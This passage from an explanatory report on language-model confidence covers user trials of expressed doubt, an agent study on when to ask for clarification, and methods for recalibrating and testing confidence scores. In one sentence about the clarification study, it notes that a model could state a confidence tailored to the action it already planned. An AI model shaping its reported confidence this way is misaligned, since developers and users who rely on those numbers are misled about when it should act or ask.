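However, matching the wording to the score did not make people's own answers to the multiple-choice questions more accurate. Across these experiments, people chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. Knowing that an answer is doubtful doesn't help much without a way to find a better one, and people had only their own knowledge and the model's reply to go on.

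The choice of phrase also affects how often people rely on an answer. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on an answer 4% of the time when it opened with "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 68% with "I'm fairly sure it's" and 92% with "I'm completely sure it's". Some near-synonyms had very different rates, such as 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's" and 84% for "I'm pretty confident it's". Every reported rate is a multiple of 4%, which suggests about 25 judgments per phrase, so chance may explain some of these differences. But the large gap between doubtful and certain phrases shows that people do respond to them.

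### Whether expressed doubt improves decisions

Two other trials measured what people did after seeing an uncertain answer. In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) gave 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions. Most participants also saw replies from a fictional AI search engine, adapted from answers that Microsoft's Copilot in Bing gave in July 2023. In two of the groups, half of the replies began by expressing doubt, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems...") or impersonally ("It's not clear, but it seems...").

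Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, ran a similar trial with 192 people and replies from GPT-4o mini. One group saw the model's stated score for the whole reply, shown as a bar. Another saw a score for each step of the argument, and a third saw words with low token probabilities highlighted in colour. In both trials, people could search the internet, and the AI was right on four of the eight questions. The percentages in the table are estimates from the researchers' statistical models.

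| Trial | What people saw | Agreed with the AI | Final answer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | No AI reply | 58.4% | 74.2% |
| Kim and colleagues | Reply without doubt | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| Kim and colleagues | First-person doubt | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| Kim and colleagues | Impersonal doubt | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| Villavicencio and colleagues | Reply without a score | 67.4% | 65.7% |
| Villavicencio and colleagues | Stated score for the reply | 65.7% | 61.7% |
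| Villavicencio and colleagues | Score for each step | 66.9% | 64.6% |
| Villavicencio and colleagues | Colours on doubtful words | 73.0% | 64.8% |

First-person doubt raised people's accuracy by nearly nine points, but Kim and colleagues had assigned the doubt at random, so it carried no information about which replies were wrong. It probably helped because the AI was right only half of the time, while people who searched on their own were right 74% of the time. Anything that made people rely less on this AI would tend to improve their answers. Within the first-person group, accuracy was almost the same on replies with doubt (75.7%) and without it (73.6%), which also suggests a general effect, much like that of a caution prompt on confidence scores. If an assistant were right 95% of the time, the same random doubt could lead people to reject good answers or waste time checking them.

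The stated score in the 2026 trial carried some information, at least in principle, but it did not improve people's answers. Accuracy was four points lower with the score, a difference that is not statistically significant. People who saw the score agreed with 55.1% of the wrong replies and 76.6% of the right ones, compared with 51.7% and 82.7% for people who did not see it. Both differences are in the wrong direction, but they are also within the margin of error. The score made people slightly less confident in their own answers.

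Neither trial can show whether any of the three remedies helps readers. GPT-4o mini reasoned step by step before it stated its score, which might count as a remedy, but no group saw a score from the same model without that reasoning. Steyvers and colleagues worked with token probabilities, and the doubt in the 2024 trial did not come from a model's confidence. A trial of a remedy would need to give one group the plain score and another group the improved score for the same answers, then measure the decisions people made. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), an experiment on risk warnings for people who seek health information from a model, measured how certain people felt about when to rely on the model, but people can feel certain and still rely on it at the wrong times.

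### Whether to show users a number at all

One could argue from these results that users should see no number. Kim and colleagues note that people often misinterpret numerical uncertainty, and even experts do. If a model gives nearly every answer more than 80%, users learn very little from the number about any particular answer. People may also rely on the displayed score instead of checking the answer. In the 2026 trial, people who saw a score for each step clicked on the AI's links in 31.8% of cases, compared with 55.7% in the group without scores, and they searched the web less. A developer can still use a score that users don't see to decide when to hold back an answer or send it to a person.

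One argument for showing a confidence score is that without one, people judge an answer by things like the length of the explanation, which Steyvers and colleagues found misleading. Kim and colleagues also cite an earlier study by Bansal and colleagues in which a system's numerical confidence improved people's performance at judging the sentiment of texts and answering questions. The 2026 trial had only 48 people in each group and used one older model's scores, so it can't rule out a benefit from better scores.

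The argument against showing users a confidence number is strongest for raw scores, because a user who sees 97% on answers that are right 83% of the time would be better off without the number. The argument is weaker for a recalibrated score that has separated right answers from wrong ones on the same kind of question. None of these trials showed readers such a score, so a developer who wants to display one should test it with users first.

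### Agents that can act or ask

An agent can have low confidence because a task is difficult or because the request is unclear. If a user asks for a shirt without giving a colour or size, more reasoning won't reveal which one the user wants, so the agent should ask. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, Matsnev (2026) therefore has the model give separate numbers at each step for its confidence in the next action and its uncertainty about the request. The uncertainty score runs from 0 for a fully specified goal to 1 for one with critical details missing, and the agent has to ask the user if it reaches 0.5.

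The June 2026 study tests this on about 100 shopping tasks and about 100 simulated household tasks per model. Matsnev removed details from half of the requests, leaving instructions such as "put a mug somewhere". The table shows how often the agent was right to ask for clarification, and how often it asked when the request was vague.

| Model | Shopping, justified | Shopping, caught | Household, justified | Household, caught |
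|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 26.7% | 10.5% | 93.8% | 48.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 54.7% | 70.0% | 59.1% | 92.9% |
| GLM-4.7 | 69.4% | 82.9% | 73.7% | 60.9% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 50.0% | 51.1% | 56.1% | 74.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.5% | 25.5% | 71.4% | 72.9% |

On a measure that combines both columns, the two-number prompt beat single-confidence prompts for every model on shopping and for four of the five on household tasks. But half of the requests were vague, so an agent that asked at random would be justified about half of the time. GPT-5.1 and GPT-OSS-120B did worse than that on shopping.

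The best threshold also differed between models. On household tasks, raising it from 0.5 to 0.75 reduced the share of vague requests that GPT-5.1 caught from 48.4% to 3.7%. For DeepSeek, the same change raised the share caught to 97.7% and the share justified to 79.6%. A developer therefore can't assume that a threshold that works for one model will work for another. The thresholds were also part of the prompt, so a model could have stated a confidence that fit the action it was going to take.

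The other number, confidence in the action, was far too high. GPT-5.1's ECE ranged from 0.24 to 0.66 across all the prompts and task sets. Matsnev concludes that such scores can rank attempts but need recalibration before anyone treats them as probabilities. An agent needs accurate probabilities because the cost formula applies here too. If a wrong action is ten times as bad as asking the user a question, the agent should act only when its chance of being right is at least 90%. An agent that states 95% when its real chance is 50% will therefore act in cases where it should ask the user first.

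Even the ranking was not always reliable. With the simplest prompt, GPT-5.1's confidence at its last step had an AUROC of 0.861 on shopping tasks and 0.849 on household tasks, but only 0.424 on tasks that used simulated websites. Recalibration that keeps the scores in the same order could not improve the ranking.

Some of the apparent predictive power of confidence scores also came from task length. On household tasks, the geometric mean of the confidence at each step gave an AUROC of 0.909. Dividing 1 by the number of steps, without using confidence, gave 0.957 because failed attempts ran longer. A developer should therefore check whether a confidence score does better than a count of steps.

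Asking for more numbers may also lower task performance. Averaged over all models and tasks, the success rate was 28.6% with the simplest prompt and 27.0% with the two-number prompt. That difference is small and may be due to chance, but on the simulated websites GPT-5.1's success rate fell from 32.1% to 19.2%. In some of the failed attempts, much of the model's reasoning was about whether the request was clear, and little was about what to do next.

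### Recalibration in practice

The simplest recalibration rule is a lookup table. A developer collects answers from the intended task, marks them right or wrong, and groups them by stated confidence. If 300 answers have a stated confidence of 95% and 240 of them are right, the system treats a stated 95% as 80%. The estimate is rough when a group is small. If 8 of 10 answers are right, the true rate could plausibly be from about 45% to 97%. When there are few marked answers, fitting a curve with one or two parameters, as temperature scaling and Platt scaling do, is safer. Isotonic regression, which fits a series of steps that never go down, is more flexible but needs more data.

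The rule also depends on how hard the questions are. In the example with 1,000 answers, 95% of those that passed were right, so a recalibrated score would show 95% for them. Suppose the company then moves to harder questions, and only 600 of 1,000 answers are right. If 71% of the right answers and 15% of the wrong ones still pass, that makes about 430 right answers and 60 wrong ones, so only 88% of those that pass are right. The score separates right from wrong as well as before, but the 95% is now too high. A developer should fit the rule again after any change in the model, the prompt or the kind of question.

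### Testing a remedy before relying on it

Because the remedies work so differently from task to task, the test questions should come from the intended task. An engineer's informal test, *A Black-Box Procedure for LLM Confidence in Critical Applications*, shows how someone without access to a model's internals might begin. The engineer asked Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5 mini and Grok 4.2 Fast for the total playing time in a season of each of eight sports leagues. Each model got each question five times in separate conversations, in two rounds. The models' stated confidence did not track their accuracy. Gemini, for example, stated 90% confidence in a figure that was almost 30% off. Answers that varied little between repeats tended to be more accurate.

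That last result is weaker than it looks, because a single wildly wrong answer among five lowers both the consistency and the average accuracy. Some answers were also consistently wrong. Two of the engineer's precautions are still worth copying. The engineer turned off the models' memory of earlier conversations, which had made repeated answers artificially consistent, and developed the procedure on half of the data before testing it on the rest.

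The main comparison is between scores with and without the remedy on the same questions. If the remedy is a caution prompt or self-verification, the developer can store the answers first and have the model rate them with and without it, so that any change in ECE or AUROC comes from the ratings. Self-consistency and step-by-step reasoning can change the answers, so the developer needs to report accuracy separately. Recalibrating the score without the remedy provides another useful comparison. If the remedy lowers ECE but leaves AUROC unchanged, recalibration will probably achieve the same result with less computation.

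The test also needs enough wrong answers. With 160 right and 40 wrong, an AUROC of 0.75 has a margin of error of very roughly 0.08, so a gain of 0.03 would be weak evidence of improvement. If the system sends some answers to a person for review, the developer should also have both versions send the same number and count the errors that each lets through. Otherwise, a remedy that only sends more answers for review will look better at finding errors.

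The developer should then repeat the test with questions reworded to keep the same meaning, and count how many answers cross the threshold, since a score may depend on the wording. Finally, the developer should compare the cost of any extra calls with the cost of the errors they catch. Suppose a developer replaces one stated confidence with agreement among five samples, and the errors among the 600 unchecked answers fall from 30 to 20. For 1,000 questions, that takes 4,000 extra calls, or 400 for each additional error caught. The change is worth making only if an uncaught error costs more than 400 calls.
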